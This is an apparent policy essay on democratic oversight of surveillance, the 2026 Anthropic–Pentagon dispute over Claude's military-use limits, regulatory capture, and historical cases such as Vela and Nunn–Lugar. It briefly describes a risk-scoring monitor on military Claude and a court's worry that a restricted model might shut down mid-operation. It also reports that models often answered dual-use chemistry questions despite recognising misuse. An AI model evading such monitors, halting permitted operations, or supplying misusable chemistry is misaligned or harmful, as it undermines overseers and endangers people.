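Democracies have misused surveillance too, and some have partly corrected themselves. In 1975 the US Senate set up a committee under Senator Frank Church to investigate the intelligence agencies, after newspapers reported that the CIA had spied on Americans. Its report *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976) described what the agencies had done over several decades:

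- The FBI had opened more than 500,000 domestic intelligence files and had at one time listed at least 26,000 people to round up in a national emergency. It had also tried to destroy Martin Luther King's reputation.
- The CIA had opened and photographed nearly 250,000 letters between 1953 and 1973.
- The NSA had obtained millions of private telegrams between 1947 and 1975 through a secret arrangement with three telegraph companies.
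- The army had kept files on an estimated 100,000 Americans.

Presidents of both parties allowed or encouraged such surveillance. Telegraph companies handed over their customers' messages for almost 30 years. Congress could have stopped these programmes, but for most of that time it did not ask about them.

After Congress began asking questions, both houses created permanent intelligence committees, and Congress limited the FBI director to a single ten-year term. The attorney general issued guidelines for the bureau. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978 required the government to get a warrant from a special court before wiretapping people in the United States for foreign intelligence.

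The new rules held reasonably well until the terrorist attacks of September 2001. President George W. Bush then let the NSA intercept some Americans' international calls without FISA warrants. The New York Times revealed this in 2005, and in 2008 Congress legalised much of it and protected the telephone companies from lawsuits. The NSA also collected records of most Americans' phone calls, with the special court's secret approval. Edward Snowden exposed this in 2013, and Congress ended the programme two years later.

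The correction was therefore real but incomplete. It came after decades of abuse, weakened in the next emergency, and depended on journalists and leakers to reveal what the overseers had missed or kept secret. It also took a lot of work. The Church Committee interviewed about 800 people and reviewed some 110,000 documents, which a committee with a few part-time staff could not have done. An agency that ran on AI would produce far more records to review.

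### Anthropic's two limits

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is the clearest recent test of whether a supplier can restrain a government. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. By January 2026 the terms for military users allowed them to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out cyber attacks, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The terms forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

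The Pentagon wanted Claude to be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to cover, and that Claude was not reliable enough to choose whom to kill. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called the concerns understandable but would not give a supplier a veto.

The word "lawful" matters because American agencies can legally buy a great deal of personal data from commercial brokers. AI could combine this data into detailed profiles of millions of people. Forethought wants Congress to close this legal gap. Until it does, a promise to obey the law does not rule out this kind of surveillance.

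| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 January | Hegseth orders "any lawful use" terms for all the Pentagon's AI contracts |
| 24 February | He gives Anthropic three days to agree, and threatens either to exclude it or to compel it to supply Claude without limits |
| 26 February | Anthropic refuses |
| 27 February | President Trump orders every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products; Hegseth forbids military contractors to do any business with the company |
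| 3 March | Hegseth formally declares Anthropic a "supply chain risk" under two laws |
| 9 March | Anthropic sues in California and in Washington |
| 26 March | Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocks the ban |
| 8 April | The appeals court in Washington refuses to suspend the designation under the second law |
| 27 August | Lin rules for Anthropic |
| 25 September | The appeals court rules for the Pentagon, by two votes to one |
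| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |

The government's behaviour was hard to reconcile with a belief that Anthropic was dangerous. Hegseth had threatened to declare the company essential to national security days before he declared it a risk. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, the Pentagon's negotiator wrote to Amodei that "we are very close here". Agencies soon began using the company's newer model, Mythos, and the NSA reportedly used it for hacking.

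### Two courts, two answers

The two rulings differ partly because they apply different laws. The law before Judge Lin covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a military system. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic would do so. The government had dropped its main claim, that the company could access Claude after delivery, and argued instead that it could not trust a firm that criticised it in the press. She concluded that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its views and had denied it a fair hearing.

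The appeals court applied a 2018 law that covers manipulation by "any person". It accepted that Anthropic meant well but held that the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The company could shape a later version of Claude through training, even if it could not change the current one. The majority also took seriously the risk that an overly restricted model might shut down during an operation, as Reuters reported in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). It found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions.

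Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress meant the law for people who deceive the government, not for a contractor that openly enforces its terms. Her reading seems closer to the law's purpose, since the Pentagon knew about both limits before it signed. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) warns that the majority's reading could be used to coerce other suppliers. CCIA, a technology trade group, has an interest because it supported Anthropic in court, but Henderson made much the same point about any company that replaced Anthropic.

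The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026) argues in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the designation under the 2018 law keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's supply chain. Lin's ruling removed the other designation and blocked the government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. In *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), Axios expected the government to appeal.

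### Who restrained the state

Anthropic did not stop the Pentagon from doing anything. According to Lin's order, it had no technical means to enforce its two written limits, and it could not see what military users asked Claude or switch the model off. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. OpenAI said its deal included safeguards, but Amodei dismissed them as "safety theater" in a message to his staff.

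The refusal was useful in making a private negotiation public, and Forethought thinks it has put surveillance and autonomous weapons on Congress's agenda. But Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business, which could discourage other companies from refusing.

Instead of writing its limits into a contract, a company could train its model to refuse certain tasks. The appeals court's reasoning makes this riskier, because a developer that trained a military model this way would be shaping its function in the way that worried the majority. The government might well accept some refusals, and it already wants its AI systems to be truthful and politically neutral. But a supplier would be safer if a law required the refusal. Forethought suggests legally requiring government AI to follow the law as well as its instructions, though it concedes that nobody has settled which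 laws the AI should follow or how it should interpret them.

The courts did more than Anthropic could. Lin protected a company from punishment for its opinions, and other companies may speak more freely as a result. But both courts were deciding how the government may treat a supplier, and neither had to rule on whether an agency may use AI to watch millions of Americans. People who do not know an agency is watching them will find it hard to sue.

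Congress could have settled the original question by writing the two limits into law or rejecting them. It had not done so when the dispute began, so Pentagon under secretary Emil Michael and Anthropic's chief executive were left to negotiate by email. Only a Pentagon directive governs autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon can withdraw it. No specific rules cover general-purpose AI in the armed forces.

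### Would better-equipped overseers help?

Congress must pass defence and intelligence bills every year, so it can regularly add rules on military AI. From January 2027 Democrats will control both houses while a Republican is president, which gives the majority a reason to investigate. The Church Committee also worked under a Democratic Senate and a Republican president, but it exposed abuses under presidents of both parties.

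Forethought's proposals would give the overseers better tools. Agencies would have to log their use of AI and keep the logs as official records. Software would report suspicious activity to a court or a congressional committee. Whistleblowers in secret agencies could speak to Congress more freely. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, would get more capacity to examine AI in national security. Congress could also revive its Office of Technology Assessment, an expert advisory body that it closed in 1995.

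Some of the necessary records already exist. The military version of Claude has a monitor that gives each request a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot block anything. An auditor with a security clearance could use such scores to decide which requests to read. This would make surveillance of Americans much easier to find than it was in the 1970s, when investigators depended on paper files and people's memories. However, it would work only if the agency could not edit the logs and the auditor had enough technical skill to notice if some were missing.

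It also matters who can dismiss the auditor. In 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency in the executive branch, reported that it could not find any instance in which the NSA's phone records programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation, which strengthened the case for ending the programme. In January 2025 President Trump removed the board's three Democratic members, leaving it with too few people to do most of its work. The head of the GAO is safer because only Congress can remove that person. But intelligence agencies have long resisted the GAO's audits, so the GAO would need a clear right of access as well as engineers.

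Expertise in a legislature is also harder to misuse than expertise in an agency that already operates surveillance systems or weapons, because legislative auditors don't command police or run cameras. They could still abuse what they learn. The House Un-American Activities Committee kept files on private citizens for decades and helped ruin many of them. Investigators should therefore see records of what officials did, but as little as possible about the people those officials were watching.

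Better overseers would help most against slow abuses like those the Church Committee found, which they might expose in months instead of decades. They would help little if the leader's party controlled the legislature and preferred not to investigate. An audit would come too late to stop a sudden coup, so limits need to be in place beforehand. Forethought suggests capping how many autonomous weapons one person can command, requiring several people to approve their use, and installing technical locks that stop them from working in certain places. Legislators would need enough expertise to write such rules, and inspectors enough to check that the armed forces had installed the locks.

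## Expert agencies and their capture by industry or by politicians

Most of the engineers who could check the safeguards on an autonomous weapon work for companies that build such systems. An agency that wants their skills has to hire them from the industry, usually for less money, and they may later go back. Some scholars think expertise lets a regulator resist industry pressure, while others think it gives the industry a way to influence the regulator.

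### Deferring to the company that knows more

In *The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry* (2017), the political scientist Nolan McCarty uses a formal model to show why ignorance is dangerous. In the model, legislators decide whether to let an agency regulate a firm. The firm has most of the knowledge about what each policy would do, and the agency can learn only by watching how the firm regulates itself. As the subject becomes more complex, the rules move closer to what the firm wants.

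A regulator can defer to industry without being corrupt. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it must set a safety limit. It can adopt the company's proposal, which is 20 points too lax, or rely on its own tests, which are typically wrong by 30 points in either direction. An honest regulator will adopt the company's proposal because the expected error is smaller. Improving the tests until they were typically wrong by 25 points would not change that decision, but improving them until they were wrong by only 10 would. A small increase in expertise may therefore not change what a regulator does.

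In McCarty's model, a firm puts less effort into regulating itself when the agency's aims differ from its own, because it fears the agency will exploit that work. The AI developer whose lawyers reportedly advised it not to help with government tests had a similar worry. A strict agency without its own testers can therefore end up knowing even less than a lenient one.

Reiss (2012), a legal scholar, argues that close ties between regulators and industry have benefits, since companies share more information with a regulator they are on good terms with. This matters a great deal to an agency that cannot gather the information itself. But a company can stop sharing when it dislikes the questions, and an agency that can run its own tests depends less on the company's goodwill.

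Congress has relied on regulators' expertise before. As McCarty explains in *Complexity, Capacity, and Capture* (2013), some reformers wanted to break up the large banks after the financial crisis of 2007, while opponents thought restructuring by the government would do more harm than good. The law that followed left the industry's basic structure intact and gave agencies more power and capacity to monitor it. Governments that neither ban frontier AI nor leave it to the companies are taking a similar approach, which works only if regulators catch up with the industry.

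### Jobs in the industry

The opposing argument, made in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023), is that the prospect of a job may corrupt a regulator more easily than a bribe. A bribe requires an explicit agreement, which a whistleblower can expose, whereas a regulator hoping for a job only has to notice whom the company has hired in the past. This may leave no evidence of wrongdoing, so ordinary anti-corruption rules do little. De Chiara and Schwarz still doubt that a complete ban on regulators moving to industry is the best answer, because it creates inefficiencies of its own. In their model, allowing these moves under certain conditions usually works better.

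*In and Out of the Revolving Door* (Toni Makkai and John Braithwaite, 1992) looked for signs of capture among Australian nursing home inspectors. It compared the inspectors' attitudes with their past jobs and career hopes, then tested whether any of these predicted how strictly they enforced the rules.

Nursing home inspectors who had been senior managers in the industry had less tough attitudes. Inspectors who hoped for an industry job were more likely to identify with the industry and to sympathise with homes that struggled to meet the standards. Having worked in the industry did not predict identification or sympathy. But neither attitudes nor careers explained much about actual enforcement. Makkai and Braithwaite concluded that capture depends mostly on the situation an inspector is in, and that barring people from moving between agency and industry is a mistake.

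They also found that tougher inspectors were more likely to leave the agency. This could make an agency more lenient even if no inspector's behavior changed. For example, if half of the recruits were tough and half were lenient, but 20% of the tough inspectors and 10% of the lenient ones left each year, the tough ones would eventually make up a third of the staff.

Until recently, much of the worry about the revolving door between regulators and industry was based on anecdotes, according to an overview by Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school. Researchers have since begun to follow individual careers, and their findings conflict. Ed deHaan and three other accounting researchers studied 336 lawyers who had worked on 284 civil cases for the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets. In 2015 they reported that the hope of a private job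 generally seemed to make these lawyers more aggressive, apparently because a strong record impressed employers, though the evidence was less reassuring for lawyers who worked in Washington. In 2018, Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them, and were also lenient towards other likely employers.

One explanation is that prospective employers can see when a lawyer wins a difficult case, whereas a patent applicant gains nothing from an examiner's strictness. AI testers could resemble either group, depending on whether their agency publishes its findings. If it does, a tester who discovers a serious flaw becomes more valuable to companies that want to avoid such flaws. If it doesn't, the company that made the model may be the only potential employer that knows about the discovery, and it may not want to hire the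 person who made it.

### What failed at three agencies

*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) warns that people diagnose capture too readily. Scholars have often quoted an 1892 letter in which the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission, America's first national railway regulator. Olney expected the commission to adopt the railways' point of view as it got older, but his letter is only a prediction by a lawyer with a stake in the outcome and doesn't show what the commission did.

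A regulator can fail in the same way because it lacks skill or money, because its mandate has conflicting goals, or because it delegates too much to the companies it oversees. Three American agencies had different combinations of these problems.

| | Atomic Energy Commission | Minerals Management Service | Federal Aviation Administration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | Excellent | Weak in drilling safety | Good, but it did not fully understand the new flight software |
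| Money | Ample | Too little for inspections | Too few staff to check most of the work directly |
| Mandate | To promote and to regulate nuclear power | To raise oil revenue and to police safety | Safety; Congress removed the duty to promote aviation in 1996 |
| Delegation | A minor problem | Heavy reliance on the industry's own standards | Boeing employees did much of the certification |

The Atomic Energy Commission had some of the best nuclear scientists in the world. In June 1956, its reactor safety advisers reported that they could not yet be confident about an experimental reactor planned near Detroit. The commission approved construction two months later and tried to keep the report from the public. The reactor partly melted in 1966, though nobody was hurt. In the early 1970s, engineers at government laboratories doubted that the emergency cooling systems in ordinary reactors would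 work, and their superiors discouraged them from saying so.

The experts had done their job in both disputes, but the leaders of the Atomic Energy Commission wanted nuclear power to grow. Congress split the agency in 1974 and gave regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission found that the old enthusiasm for promoting nuclear power still influenced the new regulator. A government that built frontier AI and regulated it through the same agency would recreate the arrangement that Congress abolished.

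The Minerals Management Service is the case that looks most like capture. It collected billions of dollars a year from oil and gas companies and also inspected their rigs, and some of its staff had accepted gifts from the industry. On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP, exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing eleven people, and the well leaked for almost three months. A columnist quoted by Carpenter and Moss called the agency "a rubber stamp for BP".

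But the agency could have missed the danger even if its staff had been perfectly honest. It had about 60 inspectors for nearly 4,000 facilities in the Gulf, and the presidential commission on the spill found that it lacked training and experience in petroleum engineering. The rig's crew misread a crucial pressure test, and no agency rule required the test or explained how to do it. The evidence of the industry's influence is better from the 1990s, when the agency considered making companies adopt formal safety management systems. The industry objected, and the systems remained voluntary until after the disaster.

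The main failure at the Federal Aviation Administration was delegation. A few dozen of its staff oversaw about 1,500 Boeing employees who did certification work on the agency's behalf. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure. Boeing had added software to its 737 MAX that could push the plane's nose down based on a single sensor. The company made the software more powerful during development, and many of the officials who had to approve the plane did not know this. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the agency about the software.

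A 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018. By December, analysts at the Federal Aviation Administration had estimated that, without a repair, there could be as many as 15 more fatal crashes over the lifetime of the fleet. The agency no longer lacked information about the danger, but it let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, perhaps because it expected Boeing to finish the repair in time. A second plane crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

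Congress responded in 2020 by requiring manufacturers to disclose more about software that affects safety and giving the agency a say in which of their employees may act on its behalf. Neither change ended delegation, which had coexisted with a very good safety record for decades. Government AI testers already rely heavily on what companies tell them. Developers often change a model between its first tests and its release, so testers need to know about late changes and be able to repeat the affected tests.

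### CAISSI loses two directors

CAISI cannot license or ban a model, so an AI company has less reason to capture it than an oil company had to influence the inspectors who oversaw it. Political capture is the more pressing danger. In June 2025 the Trump administration removed the word "safety" from the centre's name. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained at the time of "censorship and regulations" in the name of national security (Mitchell, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, 2026). Stanciuc considers the name change more than cosmetic, though the centre kept testing models (*Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, 2026).

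In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, as director. The department told Mitchell that it had decided to "move in a different direction" while Burns was completing the hiring process. But Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026) cites a Washington Post report that Burns started work on a Monday and that the White House pushed him out that Thursday because he had worked at Anthropic. Anthropic was then fighting the Pentagon over the company's limits on military use.

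The quarrel with Anthropic seems a likelier reason for Burns's departure than a conflict of interest, although the Post's sources were anonymous. It is reasonable to object to a former Anthropic employee running tests of Anthropic's and its competitors' models, but Burns could have stayed out of decisions about Anthropic, and the department knew where he had worked when it hired him. If the quarrel was the reason, the centre lost a director with experience of frontier AI because the president's officials disliked his former employer.

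His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. Fall resigned in July after about three months. Axios reported that Arvind Raman, who already ran NIST, the centre's parent body, also became the centre's acting director. He still held both jobs in November.

The White House had become more involved. Around April, Lutnick invited Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to help manage the centre, according to a report that Reuters relayed in October. By November, officials had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office, two former government officials told the Associated Press. An informal arrangement is harder for Congress to oversee than a formal transfer, because there may be no document setting out who can give which orders.

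### Five months without public reports

In June the administration told the centre to stop publishing its reviews of AI models while officials carried out the president's new executive order, the Wall Street Journal reported. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* describes this as part of a fight inside the White House over who should review the strongest models and how much the public should see.

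Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to Kratsios and Cairncross on 26 June asking them to let the centre publish as much as possible. He argued that open findings help other researchers, and cited two of the centre's evaluations of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer (Senator Budd's office, 2026). One had reported security weaknesses, and Budd thought this finding would help American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products. The centre was still not publishing in November.

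The DeepSeek reports suited an administration that wants American AI to win, yet the order to stop applied to reports like those too. The order therefore looks more like an attempt to control testing, or to keep it secret, than to hide one embarrassing result. This is only an inference, and officials could have had both motives.

ABC News reports that critics fear the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry, in which case political capture would also serve the companies. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) lists "susceptibility to outside interests" among its reasons for doubting that the administration can oversee AI. But nobody has publicly shown that an official changed one of the centre's findings, so by Carpenter and Moss's standard, political capture is plausible but unproven. The halt to publication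 makes it much harder to prove or disprove, because outsiders cannot compare the centre's conclusions with their own tests.

Some people expect closer ties to the White House to bring the centre prominence and money, and both would be useful. The aviation analysts' 2018 estimate would have saved lives if they had been able to persuade someone to ground the planes, and a tester who talks to the White House every week may find it easier to get a warning heard. So far, the closer ties have coincided with the loss of two directors and a ban on publishing. The centre's budget is still small, but it is too early to judge the effect on money because Congress takes a long time to change budgets. The centre could stay independent despite these ties if the law protected the director from dismissal without good reason and required the centre to publish its findings by a fixed date.

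OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. A company may want a stronger tester because it expects the tester to be lenient, because it thinks its own models will do well and its competitors' models will not, or because it wants help with dangers it cannot manage alone. Whatever OpenAI's motive was, a larger budget would make the centre less dependent on companies' own results if the money paid for independent tests.

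### Tests built by industry

Some of the centre's tests come from a company. Scale AI, which builds tests for AI models, released DualChem in October 2026, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). It was the company's first test under a research agreement with the centre. DualChem has 600 questions about chemistry that could serve harmless or harmful purposes. The government chose the subject. Scale says it could build similar tests in any field the government cares about, and that officials should still interpret the results and set policy.

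Scale tested about 30 frontier models on DualChem. Models often answered a question even after recognising that the answer could be misused, and some were also poor at chemistry. The average score was about 50%, and the best models scored about 67%.

The arrangement could still affect which dangers the government notices, because the people who write a test decide what counts as a dangerous answer. Scale also has commercial ties to the industry through Meta, which develops its own frontier models and bought 49% of Scale in 2025. Kratsios, who now reportedly helps manage the centre, used to be a managing director at Scale.

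These facts look suspicious, but the timing does not support the worst interpretation of them. The idea for the partnership dates from the centre's early days under President Biden, and Scale announced the agreement in February 2025, before the Senate confirmed Kratsios. A few chemists on the centre's staff could review the questions and write others. Without them, officials would have to trust Scale's judgement, much as the regulator in McCarty's model has to trust the firm.

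### Borrowed staff and paid fellows

People move in both directions between the companies and the government. Paul Christiano, who had led research on AI alignment at OpenAI, became head of AI safety at the American institute in 2024. Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, went to work for Anthropic in 2025. Former officials also join charities. Jeremy Pelter, once acting secretary of commerce, is now chief operating officer of a new security institute at the Center for AI Safety, according to the center's announcement *CAIS names former xAI leader Devin Kim president*. These moves don't prove that anyone was lenient, but staff at a testing centre can see where their colleagues found work.

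The government also brings in industry staff for limited periods. In June 2025 the US Army made four technology executives part-time lieutenant colonels to advise it. They included senior people from Meta, OpenAI and Palantir, a company that sells data software to the armed forces. That December the administration announced the Tech Force, which was to recruit about 1,000 technologists for roughly two years. Companies that joined agreed to consider its members for jobs afterwards.

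That promise should help with recruitment, since a talented engineer may accept two years of lower pay if it leads to a good job. But it also encourages her to hope for a job in the industry, and among the Australian inspectors such hopes went with sympathy for the industry. The danger is small if she modernises tax software and much greater if she tests the models of a company that has promised to consider hiring her. De Chiara and Schwarz's approach would leave the job open but attach conditions, such as a waiting period for anyone who has examined that company's models.

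Private funders pay for some of the government's AI advisers. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit, places fellows with technical knowledge in congressional offices and federal agencies. Much of its early money came from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Politico reported in 2023 that critics thought this network was drawing Congress's attention towards catastrophic risks and away from AI's present harms. Horizon has said it does not promote any particular policy. Later that year Politico reported that Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and other companies had paid for AI fellows in Congress through the American Association for the Advancement of Science.

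Many offices that take fellows would otherwise have nobody who understands AI and would have to rely on lobbyists to explain it. In McCarty's terms, a fellow gives them a source of information other than the firm. But a fellow paid by an AI company is barely more independent of the industry than a lobbyist, and if one charity funds most of the other fellows, Congress may hear the same outlook from all of them. Nobody appears to have measured whether fellows change how their offices vote or what they investigate.

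A donor can reduce the problem by paying into a common fund, letting others choose the fellows, and insisting that offices disclose who pays their fellows. Longer fellowships would also help, because someone who has to find new work within a year is already thinking about the next employer. Even then, disclosure rules cannot stop fellows from guessing which opinions would please the organisations most likely to hire them.

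## Cases in which state expertise lowered the danger

Successes of government expertise are harder to find than failures, which cause visible harm such as the deaths in the 737 MAX crashes and the loss of hospital computers to WannaCry. Successes are also easier to exaggerate, because the agencies that claim them wrote much of the history. There is a good case that four American programmes made a catastrophe less likely, and Britain's AISI is the closest equivalent for AI.

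### Listening for nuclear tests

In July 1958, scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva to discuss whether a country could test nuclear weapons secretly. Explosions in the air or the sea were fairly easy to detect, but underground explosions were harder because scientists had to distinguish them from earthquakes using distant seismographs. They had data from only one contained underground test, which the United States had carried out in Nevada the year before.

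*Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) shows that early American estimates of how hard it would be to tell nuclear tests from earthquakes were far too pessimistic. In 1959 Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would look just like a five-kiloton explosion. By the early 1970s seismologists knew the figure was about zero. Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation also calculated that a country could make the signal up to 300 times weaker by exploding its bomb in a huge cavern. The United States asked for about 20 inspections a year on Soviet soil. The Soviet Union offered three because it regarded inspections as a cover for spying.

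The Pentagon began Project Vela in 1959 to replace these guesses with measurements. The National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997) puts the project's spending on seismology before 1970 at $202 million. Before Vela, basic seismology had received about $0.7 million a year in national support. Vela's seismology money paid for research and for about 125 standard seismograph stations, most of them outside the United States. The project also built satellites to look for explosions in space and the atmosphere.

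The new data soon affected the negotiations. By 1962 it had cut the estimated number of larger shallow earthquakes in the Soviet Union from 100 a year to 40. That winter Kennedy asked for eight to ten inspections and Khrushchev offered two or three. The gap had shrunk by more than half, but the two leaders could not close it. In 1963 they settled for a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. Over the next three decades, six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, or about one a week.

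By the late 1960s, seismologists could monitor underground tests as well as the US government had wanted to in 1963. Vela had achieved its technical aim, but a few years too late for the negotiations that prompted it. Better estimates in 1959 might have led to a complete ban, though many in Congress opposed one and might have found other objections.

The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty would probably have gone ahead without the US Vela detection programme, because countries could already detect explosions in the air from sound waves, radio waves and radioactive debris. Space was the main gap in detection, and the first two Vela satellites were launched in October 1963, the month the treaty took effect. The promise of better monitoring helped in the Senate, since the Joint Chiefs of Staff had made it one of their four conditions for supporting the treaty. Their other conditions included extensive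 underground testing and continued support for the weapons laboratories. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout but did little to slow the development of weapons.

Vela depended partly on people who made bombs. *Fifty Years of Space-Based Treaty Verification* (Cowing, 2013) reports that Los Alamos supplied sensors for the satellites. Sandia, which engineers nuclear weapons, worked on them too. Staff at these laboratories knew what a nuclear explosion looked like because they had designed many. Edward Teller of the Livermore weapons laboratory used similar expertise to argue against a test ban. But the best method for recognising underground tests owed much to university scientists. Researchers at Columbia University found that explosions produce much weaker waves along the earth's surface than comparable earthquakes do, a difference seismologists could measure without knowing how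 to build a bomb.

Governments with good detectors did not have to act on what they found. In September 1979 a Vela satellite recorded a double flash over the ocean south of Africa. Many experts believe it was a secret Israeli nuclear test, but a White House panel decided that it was probably not a nuclear explosion.

### Safer warheads

On 24 January 1961, an American B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs, each more than 250 times as powerful as the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima. One went through almost its entire arming sequence as it fell. A single switch, set to "safe", kept it from exploding, according to declassified Sandia reports published by the National Security Archive (2022).

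Sandia's engineers also worked to prevent anyone from deliberately setting off a weapon without permission. In December 1960, members of Congress who toured NATO bases found German pilots sitting in planes loaded with American bombs, with a single American sentry to stop them from taking off. The Kennedy administration ordered coded locks for NATO's weapons, and by the mid-1960s most of them had one. But the Air Force and Navy kept the locks off weapons in their own custody for years, as the journalist Eric Schlosser explains in Common Dreams' *Almost Everything in Dr. Strangelove Was True* (2014). Both services feared that the codes might not arrive in a war, or that saboteurs could use the locks to disable American missiles.

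These objections had some merit, because a lock that fails in wartime weakens deterrence. Still, American missiles and bombers did not get coded switches until the early 1970s. More than one source told Schlosser that the row of zeros Sandberg mentions was the code at every Minuteman missile site, but the Air Force denies it.

Engineers who warned about accidents met similar resistance. In 1974 a Sandia vice president wrote that seven types of air-delivered weapon were unsafe enough to need modification or retirement. The Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission mostly stalled. When Sandia's staff showed officials a board of weapon parts that had been through fires and crushing, some were furious. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney banned one type of nuclear missile from bombers on peacetime alert in 1990, after a senator had taken up the issue, the heads of the laboratories had testified to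 Congress, and the Washington Post had reported the danger.

In a review of Schlosser's book on nuclear accidents, Blair (2014) concludes that the need to have weapons ready overrode concern for their safety. Secrecy hid the risks even from presidents and defence secretaries. The engineers understood the danger, but it often took someone outside the armed forces to get it fixed.

Without the safety switch, the Goldsboro bomb would very probably have exploded. The benefit of the locks is less certain, because nobody is known to have attempted an unauthorised launch before the armed forces installed them. The locks also made commanders more willing to spread weapons out in a crisis, an example of risk compensation. The United States needed safer warheads only because it had built so many. The case shows that safety engineers are valuable in a dangerous programme that already exists, but it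 does not justify starting one.

### Paying to disarm a rival

After the failed coup in Moscow in August 1991, Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar feared that the collapsing Soviet Union would lose control of its nuclear weapons. Congress let the Pentagon spend up to $400 million to help secure and destroy them. The Congressional Research Service's *The Evolution of Cooperative Threat Reduction* describes how the programme grew. The programme paid for dismantling missiles, transporting and guarding warheads, and destroying chemical weapons. Related programmes gave weapons scientists peaceful work so that they would not sell their knowledge. Between 1993 and 2014, Congress also gave the Energy Department about $6.4 billion to protect nuclear materials. By 2013, the United States was spending about $1.65 billion a year on all such work worldwide, less than 1% of its defence budget.

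The Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Nunn–Lugar CTR Scorecard* (2013) gives the results.

| Soviet-era weapons | Number around 1994 | Eliminated by May 2013 | Target for 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear warheads (deactivated) | 13,300 | 7,616 | 9,265 |
| Intercontinental ballistic missiles | 1,473 | 926 | 1,288 |
| Submarine-launched ballistic missiles | 936 | 695 | 748 |
| Ballistic missile submarines | 48 | 33 | 40 |
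| Bombers | 233 | 155 | 155 |

The agency reports that it had deactivated 82% of the target number of warheads, but only 57% of the 1994 stock. A deactivated warhead is out of service but not necessarily dismantled. Arms treaties already required Russia to scrap many of its missiles, so it would have scrapped some without American money, though probably more slowly.

The programme's clearest success was in Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus. The three countries had inherited thousands of Soviet warheads and gave them all up within a few years. Diplomacy might have achieved this without the programme, but dismantling the weapons was expensive and the countries' economies were collapsing. Since Russia's invasions, some Ukrainians have regretted giving up the weapons.

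The effect on theft is harder to judge. In the 1990s newspapers reported that Russian nuclear material was appearing on western Europe's black market, and the sites that held such material often had poor security and incomplete records. Better fences and records must have made theft more difficult, but nobody can say how many thefts they prevented. Russia could later afford to do much of this work itself, so American help was probably most valuable in the first ten years.

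In this case the United States reduced the danger by helping a rival guard its weapons better. Russia could have spent the money it saved on new weapons, but the submarines it scrapped could not be returned to service. The programme's later work was easier to misuse. By the 2016 budget, biological projects, including support for laboratories that handle dangerous germs, made up nearly 60% of the Pentagon's request for the programme.

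The work also depended on Russia's consent. In 2013 Russia let the main agreement lapse, partly because it no longer wanted American contractors at its military sites. In late 2014 it refused further help securing its weapons-grade uranium and plutonium.

### Advice without power

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 because members felt outmatched by the executive branch's experts. A board with members from both parties and both houses oversaw it. By the time it closed, OTA had more than 200 staff and cost about $20 million a year. It published about 750 reports and papers in its 24 years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*.

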